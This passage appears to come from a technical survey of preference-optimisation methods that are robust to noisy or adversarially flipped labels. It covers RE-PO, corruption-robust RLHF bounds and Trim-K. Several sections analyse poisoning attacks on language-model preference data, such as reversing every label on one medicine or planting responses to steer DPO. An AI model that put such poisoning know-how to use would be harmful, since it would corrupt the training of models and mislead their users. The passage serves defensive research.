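RE-PO assumes that every pair has a noise-free preference, the label that the annotator would have given without error. A hidden variable z is 1 if the recorded label matches that preference and 0 otherwise. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that z is 1 for one of their labels. When RE-PO is applied to DPO, the policy gives probability σ(m) that the labelled winner is better, where m is the margin.

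The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to combine the two into a confidence q that the label is correct:

q = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

Suppose an annotator has reliability η = 0.9 and the policy gives the labelled winner a 0.2 chance of being better. A correct label then has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a wrong one 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the confidence in the label is q = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. If the policy's probability is 0.05, q drops to 0.32. In log-odds, the confidence is m + log(η/(1 − η)), so the annotator's reliability adds a fixed amount to the policy's margin m. At η = 0.9, confidence falls below one half when the margin is below −2.2.

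The maximisation step updates the policy and the reliabilities separately. The policy trains on both possible labels, weighted by confidence:

loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

Each annotator's new η is the average q over all their labels. Computing this exactly would take a full pass over the data after every policy update, so Cao and colleagues use a running average. After each batch, they move η a fraction α (10% by default) of the way towards the average q of that annotator's labels in the batch. Their main experiments made only one pass over the data, so RE-PO computed q once for each label and kept only the policy and the η values from one batch to the next.

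### Doubtful labels lose influence but are not reversed

At q = 0.32, the loss gives the reversed label about twice the weight of the original, but the net gradient still pushes the policy towards the original label. The original label pushes with strength q × σ(−m) = 0.32 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31. The reversed label pushes back with strength (1 − q) × σ(m) = 0.68 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, because the policy already agrees with the reversed label. Cao and colleagues' claim that low confidence flips the direction of training towards the true preference therefore does not hold here.

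The gradient weight is q − σ(m), which is positive whenever η is above one half. The table shows this weight for η = 0.9.

| Policy's probability for the labelled winner | Confidence q | RE-PO gradient weight | DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

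UDPO, the bounded loss described earlier, uses these same weights when its flip rate is ε = 1 − η. When RE-PO recomputes q for every batch, its policy update is the same as UDPO's. But the developer must supply ε for UDPO, while RE-PO estimates it during training, separately for each annotator if the dataset records who gave each label.

An annotator's estimated reliability can also fall below one half, in which case RE-PO trains on the opposite of that annotator's choices. This corrects the labels of someone who misread the instructions and consistently pressed the wrong button, but it also wrongly reverses the preferences of someone whose tastes differ from the majority's.

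### What the convergence theorem proves

The theorem covers only the reliability update. It assumes that the policy is perfectly calibrated (its probabilities match the true noise-free preferences), that those probabilities differ from 50% on at least some pairs, and that the annotator provides unlimited labels. Under these conditions, repeated updates bring η to its true value.

For example, if the noise-free preference favours response A 90% of the time on a group of pairs, an annotator whose true reliability is 0.8 will favour A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of their labels. Starting from a reliability estimate of η = 0.9, RE-PO assigns a confidence of 0.99 to the labels that favour A and 0.5 to the rest. The average over all the labels, 0.86, becomes the new η. Further updates give 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, approaching 0.8. The proof works because, with the policy fixed, the likelihood of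 the labels has a single peak as a function of η, and each update moves η towards it.

The theorem does not bound how far the trained policy is from optimal or how many preference pairs training needs. It also assumes the policy is correct before the reliability estimates are, but in practice RE-PO has to learn both from the same labels.

### The policy judges the labels that train it

In the example, suppose the policy has learnt the 74% frequency in the labels instead of the true 90%. The same update then raises η from 0.90 to 0.91 and eventually towards 1, because this policy matches the labels exactly if the annotator is perfect. If the policy were certain of A, the update would lower η to 0.74. All three combinations of policy and reliability fit the labels equally well, and FA-DPO's flip rates have the same ambiguity.

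A second annotator on the same group of pairs helps only partly. If 60% of that person's labels favour A, their estimated reliability is 0.63 under the calibrated policy and 0.71 under the policy that learnt the raw frequency. Under either policy, this is lower than the first annotator's, so the ranking stays the same even when the estimates are wrong.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, set out when one can determine annotators' error rates from labels alone. One annotator is generally not enough, and neither are two without further information about the examples. Three informative annotators are enough if their errors are independent given the true answer and one assumes which way round the labels go. The last assumption is necessary because swapping the true and false labels throughout leaves the data unchanged. RE-PO makes this assumption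 by starting every η at one half or above.

RE-PO does not fully use repeated labels. Its likelihood treats four labels on one pair as four separate observations, so agreement among annotators affects its reliability estimates only through the policy. Huang and colleagues estimate reliability from the conflicting labels on each pair and then use it to weight the training loss. Their method needs several labels per pair, but agreement among annotators provides evidence that does not depend on the policy.

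Shared mistakes are the worst case for RE-PO. Suppose three of ten annotators know a technical subject and the other seven share the same misconception about it. The policy learns the majority's wrong answer, so the three experts appear to be wrong there. If the subject makes up a fifth of their work and they are right about everything else, their η falls towards 0.8 while the others' rises towards 1. Since each person has a single η, the experts' labels also lose weight on subjects where nobody disputes them. Spammers who answer at random do much less damage because their errors tend to cancel out. Even with independent errors, EM may settle on a poor solution because, as Raykar and colleagues note, it is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum of the likelihood. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) obtained a near-optimal convergence rate for the Dawid–Skene model in *Spectral Methods meet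 EM* by first computing a good starting point.

Khetan and colleagues prove a result that is closer to what RE-PO would need, because it does not assume a calibrated model. It applies to binary labels and requires fresh data in each round. Its bound on the error in each worker's estimated error rate includes sixteen times the error of the best available model, so it is informative only if some model is almost always right. No model is that accurate on most preference data, because people sincerely disagree. The proof also requires more than 50,000 labels per worker for 227 workers at 95% confidence.

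### The reply and the controlled test

Cao and colleagues accept that their theorem describes an idealised case and treat it as a guide to average behaviour. They also argue that RE-PO relies little on the policy early in training. When every margin is near zero, the confidence in a label equals the annotator's η, and the loss amounts to label smoothing. The policy's preferences affect the confidence more only as its margins grow. This only postpones the problem, since a policy that has learnt a shared mistake will have large margins in favour of it.

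They tested RE-PO's reliability estimates on data with known noise. They made copies of UltraFeedback for simulated annotators, reversed a controlled share of the labels in each copy, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They measured each annotator's true reliability against GPT-4o's labels, which they treated as correct. With one annotator, RE-PO's estimate closely followed the true reliability as they added noise. With two, the estimate for the unaltered copy stayed steady while the estimate for the other fell along with its true reliability.

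This is good evidence that the two updates can work together outside the theorem's assumptions, but the test conditions were favourable. Each simulated annotator labelled a full copy of the dataset, which gives far more labels per person than real projects collect. The added errors were random, so the policy could still learn the right pattern from the majority of labels. The test did not cover annotators who make the same mistake on the same kind of question.

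Some of the labels to which RE-PO gives low confidence do look wrong. In one pair, the prompt asked for a single category number and nothing else. The labelled winner gave the right number, then invented and solved further exercises, some incorrectly. The labelled loser gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO's confidence in this label was 0.037. In a second published example, with a similarly rambling winner, it was 0.011. Both examples are hand-picked, and in both the winner is much longer than the loser. Margins add up over tokens, so long responses can reach extreme margins more easily. RE-PO may therefore be better at catching this kind of error than subtler ones.

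Cho and colleagues tested the circularity more directly in PLC-DPO, which also uses the policy's margins to judge labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip score than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. The margins therefore contain useful information about errors, but far from enough to identify them all. PLC-DPO normally waits before correcting labels and holds back when its scores are uncertain. Removing both precautions reduced its average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, eliminating its advantage.

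### AlpacaEval 2

The main experiments applied RE-PO to four losses: DPO, IPO, SimPO (which drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over response length) and CPO (which adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred response). Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

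| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama 3, standard | Llama 3, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved all eight results, by an average of 3.4 points. It increased training time by about 11% on average, but by 32 to 40% for SimPO.

These results do not test how well RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability, because the datasets don't record who made each label. Cao and colleagues instead treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator. With a single η, RE-PO amounts to UDPO with a flip rate learnt during training.

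The gains for IPO and CPO may come from a change in the loss as well as from the weighting. RE-PO needs a preference probability for every loss, and defines it as σ(loss with the label reversed − loss as labelled). For IPO, this turns the squared loss into a logistic loss like DPO's with a different scale. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses that are not likelihoods.

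### The seven-point gain depends on the settings

The largest gain, seven points for DPO on Mistral, appears at one combination of settings. With the starting reliability at 0.9, the length-controlled win rate was 35.5%. At 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 it was 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%, only 2.4 to 2.9 points above DPO. The win rate is over four points higher at 0.9 than at the values on either side, which may partly reflect a lucky run. The sampling error on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts is about one and a half points, before counting variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues also compared settings on the benchmark they used for the main results, which favours whichever setting happened to score best there.

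The raw win rate, uncorrected for length, supports the smaller figure. It was 33.0% at a starting reliability of 0.9 and 33.3% at 0.75, against 28.6% for DPO. An earlier version of the study included results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions. The default setting scored 14.7% there, while the other three starting values scored between 11.8% and 12.4%, no better than DPO's 12.4%.

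The update speed α also affected the results. With α at 0.01 and 0.001, where η barely moves, the length-controlled win rates were 30.1% and 30.9% respectively, and the raw win rates were slightly below DPO's. This suggests that learning η helped more than a well-chosen fixed value would have, but the evidence is weak because each setting was run only once.

### Real annotators

MultiPref is a better test of the central idea because it records who made each label. Cao and colleagues trained on it with a separate η for each of its 227 annotators. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 30.2% under DPO to 32.9% under RE-PO for Mistral, and from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama 3. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from using a separate η for each annotator.

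Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but a tail of annotators scored well below that. Cao and colleagues tried starting values from 0.80 to 0.99 and found the tail every time, which suggests that it reflects something in the labels. But the main group moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose. If the estimates had converged as the theorem describes, the starting value would have made no difference. MultiPref has about 10,500 pairs with four labels each, or fewer than 200 labels per annotator, so full convergence would be surprising.

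Annotators in the tail may be careless or may have different preferences, and *Diverging Preferences* found such differences to be common in MultiPref. RE-PO cannot account for them because it assumes a single noise-free preference. An annotator with η = 0.6 starts with a gradient weight of 0.1, a quarter of the weight at η = 0.9, whatever the reason for the low score.

### A less favourable outside test

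Cho and colleagues compared RE-PO with DPO across 57 combinations of training dataset, model and test set. RE-PO's average win rate against DPO was 49.2%. On UltraFeedback without added flips, it averaged 51.2% with Llama-3-8B, 48.9% with Mistral-7B and 44.0% with Qwen2.5-7B.

Flipping 30% of the labels raised RE-PO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data from 46.0% to 55.1% on Nectar-60k, but only from 49.2% to 49.8% on ORPO-mix-40k. Ties are a separate weakness in principle, because RE-PO has to treat one response as better. If the policy gives two equally good responses a 50% chance each, an arbitrary label still has a weight of 0.4 at η = 0.9. But when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with exact ties, RE-PO's win rate against DPO rose from 46.8% to 51.6%, so ties seem to harm DPO at least as much.

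The two studies differ in ways that could explain some of the gap. Cho and colleagues were testing a rival method and used the same settings for every dataset and model, while RE-PO's largest published gain depended on its starting reliability. Cho and colleagues also started from models with only basic instruction training and used ready-made response pairs, whereas Cao and colleagues used the models' own responses. A developer adopting RE-PO would therefore have to tune it on their own data, usually with only noisy labels.

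## Guarantees when an adversary controls a share of the comparisons

RE-PO can identify a careless annotator because random mistakes conflict with the pattern in everyone else's labels. If an attacker alters every label on one narrow subject, no unaltered labels on that subject remain for the altered ones to conflict with.

The proofs for rDPO and SymPO fail against this attacker for a related reason. Both average over label flips that occur with the same probability ε for every pair. In the earlier example, where an attacker reverses all 50 labels about one medicine, the error rate on those pairs is 100%. The factor 1 − 2ε in SymPO's proof is then −1, so minimising the noisy loss on those pairs maximises the clean loss. With ε set to 0.05, rDPO adds 0.056 to the gradient weight of every label, which strengthens the push toward the wrong drug on all 50 pairs.

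### What the attacker may change

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can inspect all n comparisons and then change up to cn of them, by replacing responses as well as reversing labels.

Replacing responses gives the attacker more power than reversing labels. In a log-linear model, each pair shifts the weights in proportion to the difference between its two responses' features. A planted response with unusual features therefore shifts the weights in a direction that few honest pairs counteract. This threat is realistic when outsiders contribute whole comparisons to an open dataset. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, who also sees everything but can change only labels. This attacker is more like a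 dishonest annotator who receives ready-made pairs.

### Why more data cannot remove all of the error

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the attacker controls 5% of the labels. In one world, A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, so under the Bradley–Terry model 55% of honest labels favour A. In the other world, B's reward is 0.2 higher and 45% of honest labels favour A. The attacker changes five labels in every hundred from A to B in the first world, and five from B to A in the second. Both datasets now split evenly, so no method can tell which world produced them.

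A policy that answers A with probability q loses 0.2 × (1 − q) in the first world and 0.2 × q in the second, so it loses at least 0.1 in one of them. Collecting more evenly split labels does not reduce this loss. For small c, the two rewards can differ by about 4c while the datasets remain indistinguishable, so the unavoidable loss is about 2c.

Poor coverage multiplies this loss. If only a fifth of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are between much worse responses, the attacker can use the whole budget on that fifth and shift its labels by 25 percentage points. The data then look the same whether A is truly preferred 75% or 25% of the time. The rewards of A and B differ by 1.1 in either case, and the unavoidable loss rises to 0.55.

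The known lower bounds come from offline reinforcement learning, where the data contain rewards instead of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Xuezhou Zhang and co-workers that the worst-case error is at least on the order of d × c, where d is the number of features. An attacker can cause this error by changing only the rewards. The bound also applies to preference data because learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from rewards.

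### Fit the reward, then plan for the worst

Mandal and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to prove that a method can come close to this limit using preference data. They consider sequences of H decisions, with rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in d known features. For a language model, the whole response can count as a single decision, so H is 1 in what follows.

The method first fits a reward model to the (1 − c)n pairs that the model explains best. Choosing the pairs and the reward weights together is hard, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs with the highest likelihood under the current weights and refitting the weights to those pairs. It stops when the improvement falls below c².

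ROPO alternates in much the same way, but its proof could not establish that the discarded pairs were the bad ones. Mandal and colleagues don't need to establish this, because at most cn of the pairs they keep are altered, which limits those pairs' combined pull on the weights. At least (1 − 2c)n of the kept pairs are unaltered, and if these vary enough in every direction, their pull back toward the true weights grows with distance. The two pulls balance at a distance from the true weights that is nearly proportional to c.

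Planted responses with extreme features could give the attacker more influence than the limit allows. Before fitting the reward, the algorithm therefore estimates the features' spread in each direction, using a method that tolerates altered data. It then rescales the features so that every direction has the same spread, and filters out the remaining outliers.

The theorem also requires the honest data to have a variance of at least 5c in every direction. This largely excludes the case where ROPO's filter failed, in which six of ten similar pairs had reversed labels. The requirement is severe for a language model. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, the variances of the feature differences add up to at most 4 across all d directions, so the smallest is at most 4/d. With d = 4,096, c can be at most about 0.02%, or 12 pairs in 60,000.

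When coverage is weaker, the fitted weights may be badly wrong in directions that the data barely represent. Mandal and colleagues then build a confidence set of all weights whose average log-likelihood is close enough to that of the fitted weights. The allowed difference is 6c√d plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The 6c√d term allows for the attacker's changes, and extra data doesn't reduce it.

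The algorithm then chooses a policy pessimistically. It scores each policy by its lowest reward, relative to a reference policy, under any weights in the confidence set, and picks the policy with the highest score. The reference policy is needed because preferences reveal only differences in reward. This method favors responses that are decent under all plausible rewards over those that are excellent under some and terrible under others.

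To find this policy, the algorithm searches the confidence set for the weights under which the best policy has the lowest value. It adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this value, and at each step it calls a corruption-robust reinforcement learning routine to find the best policy for the current weights. One version uses an existing routine, R-LSVI, which returns a policy and its value but not the slope of that value with respect to the weights, so the algorithm has to estimate the slope by calling R-LSVI again at many randomly shifted weights. Mandal and colleagues therefore designed a second routine that returns the slope directly, as the average features of the best policy's responses.

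### How the bound depends on coverage

The table shows how the part of the bound on the suboptimality gap that remains with unlimited data depends on c.

| Coverage assumption | What the data must represent | Growth with c | Cut in c that halves the bound | Calls to the robust routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every direction in feature space | Almost c | About 2-fold | 1 |
| Relative condition number | The directions in which the target policy differs from the data | c^(1/4) | 16-fold | About d⁵/c³ |
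| Relative condition number and generalised coverage ratio | The same, plus a stricter condition on the target policy's average features | √c | 4-fold | About 1/c |

When a weaker condition replaces uniform coverage, the exponent on c falls from almost 1 to 1/4. Adding a condition on the generalised coverage ratio raises the exponent to 1/2. This is an extra assumption because neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other.

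The "almost c" bound under uniform coverage multiplies c by exp(√log(1/(2δc))), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. At realistic values such as c = 1% and δ = 5%, this factor is about 14, so the term is 0.14, larger than √c = 0.1. Uniform coverage improves the bound only at smaller values of c, or through the other constants.

The original proof omitted one of those constants. Zhou and colleagues found a reversed inequality in the 2024 version. The error had hidden a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The 2026 revision includes a factor of exp(2L), where L is the largest feature length.

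### Labels flipped for privacy and altered by an attacker

Some wrong labels are introduced deliberately to protect annotators' privacy. In randomised response, a technique from survey research, software reverses each annotator's answer with a known probability ε before anyone else sees it, so no single label reveals what the person chose. Zhou and colleagues analyse this privacy noise together with an attacker who alters a share c of the labels, either before or after the random flips.

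To undo the privacy noise, the method codes each label z as 1 or 0 and replaces it with (z − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which equals the clean label on average. For log-linear policies, the resulting loss is the rDPO loss up to rescaling. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee against an attacker for rDPO, and for plain DPO when ε = 0.

With high probability, the error in the fitted weights is at most a constant times

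√c/γ + 1/(γ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n) if the attacker acts before the random flips, and

√c/(γ(1 − 2ε)) + 1/(γ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n) if the attacker acts afterwards.

As in the rDPO bound, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function on any pair. The second term vanishes as the dataset grows, and the first remains.

The square root comes from the most concentrated attack. Suppose only a share c of the pairs vary in some direction, and the attacker alters all of them. The attacker's average effect in that direction is proportional to c, while the standard deviation of the data there is about √c, so the error relative to that spread is c/√c = √c. Uniform coverage rules out such thinly covered directions. Under this condition, Zhou and colleagues prove that for reward-model training the lasting part of the gap is at most of the order c/(γξ), where ξ is the variance in the least varied direction. In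 the best case, ξ is 1/d and this matches the lower bound of d × c, apart from the factor 1/γ. They conjecture that the dependence on ξ cannot be improved. Under weaker coverage, the upper bound of √c and the lower bound of c do not yet match, according to both their analysis and later work on several agents.

When the weight error is converted into a suboptimality gap, the gap for a separate reward model with a pessimistic policy depends on how well the data cover one target policy. For DPO, the gap depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, because DPO has no way to avoid responses whose reward is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence.

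Under the same relative condition number, Mandal and colleagues' bound grows as c^(1/4), while Zhou and colleagues obtain a bound that grows as √c with a much simpler algorithm. The improvement holds only when the attacker cannot alter the responses, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a better result for an easier problem.

The DPO bound is also loose. Even with perfect coverage, β = 0.1 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is smaller than the largest gap the assumptions allow only if c is below about 1%. The bound holds for plain DPO when there are no random flips, so it gives a developer who is worried only about an attacker no reason to switch to a robust loss. The protection comes from the limits on the weights and features, which the theorem imposes on both plain DPO and rDPO.

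### Why the order matters

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A, the privacy noise reverses 27% of answers, and an attacker can change 5% of the labels from A to B. If the attacker acts first, support for A falls to 55%. The privacy noise then lowers it to 52%, and correcting for the noise brings it back to 55%, five points below the true figure.

If the random flips come first, they reduce support for A from 60% to 54.6%. The attacker then lowers it to 49.6%, and the correction turns this into 49%. The attack has now lowered the corrected estimate by nearly eleven points and reversed the majority. Privacy noise shrinks the majority the attacker must overturn, and the correction then magnifies the attacker's changes by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or about 2.2 here.

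If an attacker edits the dataset after annotation, careless annotators have the same effect as privacy noise. At ε = 0.4, the factor is 5. Protecting the finished dataset from tampering therefore matters more when the labels were already noisy.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the order of corruption and privacy flips matters by training GPT2-large with rDPO on 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial choices. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's. With 27% privacy flips and c = 0.1, the win rate was 69.6% when corruption came first and 65.4% when it came second, a difference that chance could explain given the spread across five runs. With 38% privacy flips, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

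The corrupted labels in this experiment were chosen at random, so it contains no adversary. In this set-up, corrupting last also leaves more labels wrong, about 34% against 32% in the first comparison and 44% against 40% in the second. The results confirm that order matters for a neural network, but they don't test the guarantee against a targeted attack.

### A faster rate for ordinary random flips

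When c = 0, the analysis also improves the guarantee for rDPO under random flips, which are mathematically equivalent to privacy noise. If the sample does not cover every direction, Zhou and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2), compared with the original n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes four times as many pairs instead of sixteen.

The loss and training procedure stay the same, and only the proof is new. Zhou and colleagues measure the error as if every direction had a little extra variance, of the order d/n. This keeps the measure well behaved in directions the sample doesn't cover, and the amount it adds to the bound shrinks as √(d/n). The bound still requires the data to cover every policy in the class.

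### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the adversarial model to several agents that act together but want different things. Each comparison has one preference label per agent, and the attacker can rewrite a share c of the comparisons in full. Because there is no single reward to maximise, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error measure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could still gain from such a change.

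The Nash gap depends on c in the same way as with one agent, but is multiplied by the number of agents. It is almost proportional to c under uniform coverage, and to √c if the data cover an equilibrium and every policy that one agent could switch to from it. Covering the equilibrium alone is not enough, because the data would then not show whether an agent could do better by deviating.

The algorithms behind these two bounds have to evaluate every combination of policies, which is intractable. A third algorithm computes a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker goal in which the agents may coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. It also achieves √c, but its running time contains the term (nd)^log(1/c), where n is the number of agents. For two agents, 4,096 features and c = 1%, that is about 10¹⁸ operations. Nika and colleagues leave implementing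 their algorithms to future work.

### What a developer can run

Only the loss that Zhou and colleagues analyse is ready to use with language models, because it is rDPO, or plain DPO if there are no random flips to correct. Their theorem, like the others for log-linear policies, no longer applies once training changes the features.

A developer could also apply the trimming step of Mandal and colleagues to a neural reward model, repeatedly dropping the least likely pairs and retraining. The version with a guarantee is far more demanding. To estimate the features' spread, it uses a theoretical algorithm that needs a number of pairs polynomial in d, with an exponent that rises as c falls. The pessimistic search with R-LSVI needs about d⁵/c³ calls to the robust routine, each a full policy optimisation. For d = 4,096 and c = 1%, that is roughly 10²⁴ calls. The improved routine reduces this to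 around a hundred, but it also assumes linear rewards. Mandal and colleagues note that extending the search beyond linear rewards would need new proof techniques.

A developer could apply pessimism more simply than the algorithm does, by training several reward models on different parts of the data and scoring each response by the lowest of their rewards. An attacker who controls all the comparisons on one subject would still corrupt every model, and no theorem here covers this shortcut. The only simulations Mandal and colleagues mention are preliminary ones on a large grid-world, a simple navigation task, and they describe a test on language model fine-tuning as interesting but challenging.

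## Trim-K: removing the comparisons whose reversal would do most damage

The trimming step of Mandal and colleagues drops the pairs that fit the reward model worst, so altered labels can influence which pairs remain. Yang, Xu and Lai's Trim-K (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, 2026) chooses which pairs to drop without using the labels. They consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can reverse up to K labels but cannot change the responses. Trim-K removes the K pairs whose reversal would change training most, then runs ordinary DPO on the rest. They prove a bound on how far the result can be from DPO trained on clean labels, but the same reasoning gives a smaller bound for ordinary DPO without trimming.

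### A reversal shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

For a log-linear policy, let v = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) be the difference between the features of the two responses. DPO's gradient on the pair is −σ(−m)βv, where m is the margin. Reversing the label changes the sign of both v and m, so the gradient becomes σ(m)βv. The difference between the two gradients is

σ(m)βv + σ(−m)βv = βv,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. At a margin of 3, for example, the two weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and at a margin of zero both are 0.5. The reversal shifts the gradient by the same vector in both cases, so a developer can calculate the shift before training starts.

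Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) had already used this fact in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* to study how an attacker could steer DPO towards a chosen policy by reversing labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker who adds pairs instead can succeed with a number proportional to the size of the clean dataset. Their lower bound on the number of pairs needed grows with the squared distance between the chosen policy and the reference policy, but it is uninformative when the clean dataset is large.

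The length of the shift, s = β‖v‖, is the pair's impact score. Reversing a label changes the direction of v but not its length, so the attacked dataset gives the same scores as the clean one. A high score means the two responses have very different features. It is not evidence that the label is wrong.

Robust regression has a similar remedy for data points with unusual inputs. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) explains that limiting the effect of large errors in the outcome does not protect against such points, so some estimators also reduce their weight. But *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), a review, notes that the weights Mallows proposed in 1975 reduce the influence of unusual points even when they follow the general pattern, which makes the estimate less efficient.

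### Hard, soft and regularised trimming

Hard trimming, the basic version of Trim-K, sorts the pairs by score once and deletes the top K. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the top K, giving the pair at rank r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). The remaining pairs keep full weight. In the main experiment K is 48,000 and the temperature τ is 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K has 0.30, and the last one has almost 1. The method approaches hard trimming as τ falls and plain DPO as τ rises.

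Both versions also have a regularised variant, which adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the loss. The penalty keeps the trained weights θ near the reference policy's weights θ_ref, whether or not any labels are wrong.

### Two sources of error

The guarantee compares the average gradient on the trimmed, attacked dataset with the average gradient on the full clean dataset. Let n be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K largest scores, and δ the largest score that remains after trimming. The distance between the two gradients has two parts:

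- the bias from dropping clean pairs, which is at most (S + Kδ)/n
- the effect of surviving reversals, which is at most Kδ/(n − K), because at most K reversed labels remain and none of them shifts the gradient by more than δ.

These limits hold for every choice of K labels, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence. Soft trimming has a similar two-part bound.

Yang and colleagues convert the gradient error into a bound on the trained policy. They assume that training stays within a distance R of the reference weights, that the remaining pairs vary in every direction, and that each step uses the whole dataset. If Δ is the sum of the two parts and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in that region, the trained weights are at most Δ/μ from those of clean DPO. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most ½(Δ/μ)². The penalty adds λ to the curvature but also adds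 a bias of up to λR, so the bound on the weights becomes (Δ + λR)/(μ + λ).

Unlike the statistical bounds for a corrupted share, this bound needs no assumption about how honest people label. But it only limits the distance from clean DPO, so staying close preserves any mistakes already in the clean labels.

A small shift in the average gradient can also do serious harm on a narrow subject. The earlier attack reversed all 50 labels about one medicine. If the two answers in each of those pairs differ only in the name of a drug, their features may be similar and the pairs' scores low. Trim-K with K = 50 could then delete 50 unrelated pairs and keep every reversed label.

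### Plain DPO has the smaller bound

The theorem alone does not show that trimming helps, because its closed-form bound for Trim-K is never smaller than the bound for plain DPO. K reversals shift plain DPO's average gradient by at most S/n, while the bound for Trim-K is S/n + Kδ/n + Kδ/(n − K). For example, if K is 50, and 50 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2 while the rest have a score of 0.2, the bound is 0.10 for plain DPO and 0.12 for Trim-K.

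Trimming can still help because the actual bias may be far below its limit. The bias equals K/n times the distance between the average clean gradients of the dropped and kept pairs, so it almost disappears when the two averages are nearly the same. The error then comes almost entirely from the reversed pairs that were not trimmed, which contribute about 0.01 in the example, a tenth of plain DPO's bound.

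High-scoring pairs tend to have large gradients, so the averages will usually match only if the dropped pairs' gradients largely cancel out. In that case, an attacker cannot shift plain DPO's gradient by the full 0.10 either. But reversing the 25 high-scoring pairs whose gradients point one way, together with 25 low-scoring pairs, could still shift it by about 0.055. Trimming would then be worthwhile, but a developer cannot check the condition directly because it depends on the clean labels. Yang and colleagues caution that their result "does not rank robust DPO methods".

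The bound on the trained weights is also too loose to be useful. Any two sets of weights within R of the reference weights are at most 2R apart, so a bound above 2R adds no information. In the main experiment, which has 384 features, the bound without the penalty is more than 300 times 2R for every possible R, because the curvature is tiny in the direction where the data vary least. With the penalty at λ = 0.001, the bound still exceeds 2R unless δ, the largest remaining score, is below about R/430. Clean DPO moved about 20 from the reference weights, and at R = 20, δ would have to be below 0.05 on a scale that runs up to 2.

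### The main experiment

Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers. A frozen sentence-embedding model turned each prompt and response into 384 features, and training adjusted one weight per feature. The resulting policy assigns probabilities to ready-made responses rather than generating text. Yang and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence from clean DPO's policy over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The divergence is zero when the policy matches clean DPO's, and it does not measure the quality of the responses.

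Each attack reversed 30% of the labels. The paper describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. Trim-K used the exact number of reversals as K, and rDPO used the true reversal rate. In the table, lower values are better.

| Method | No attack | Random reversals | Highest-scoring pairs reversed | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
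| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

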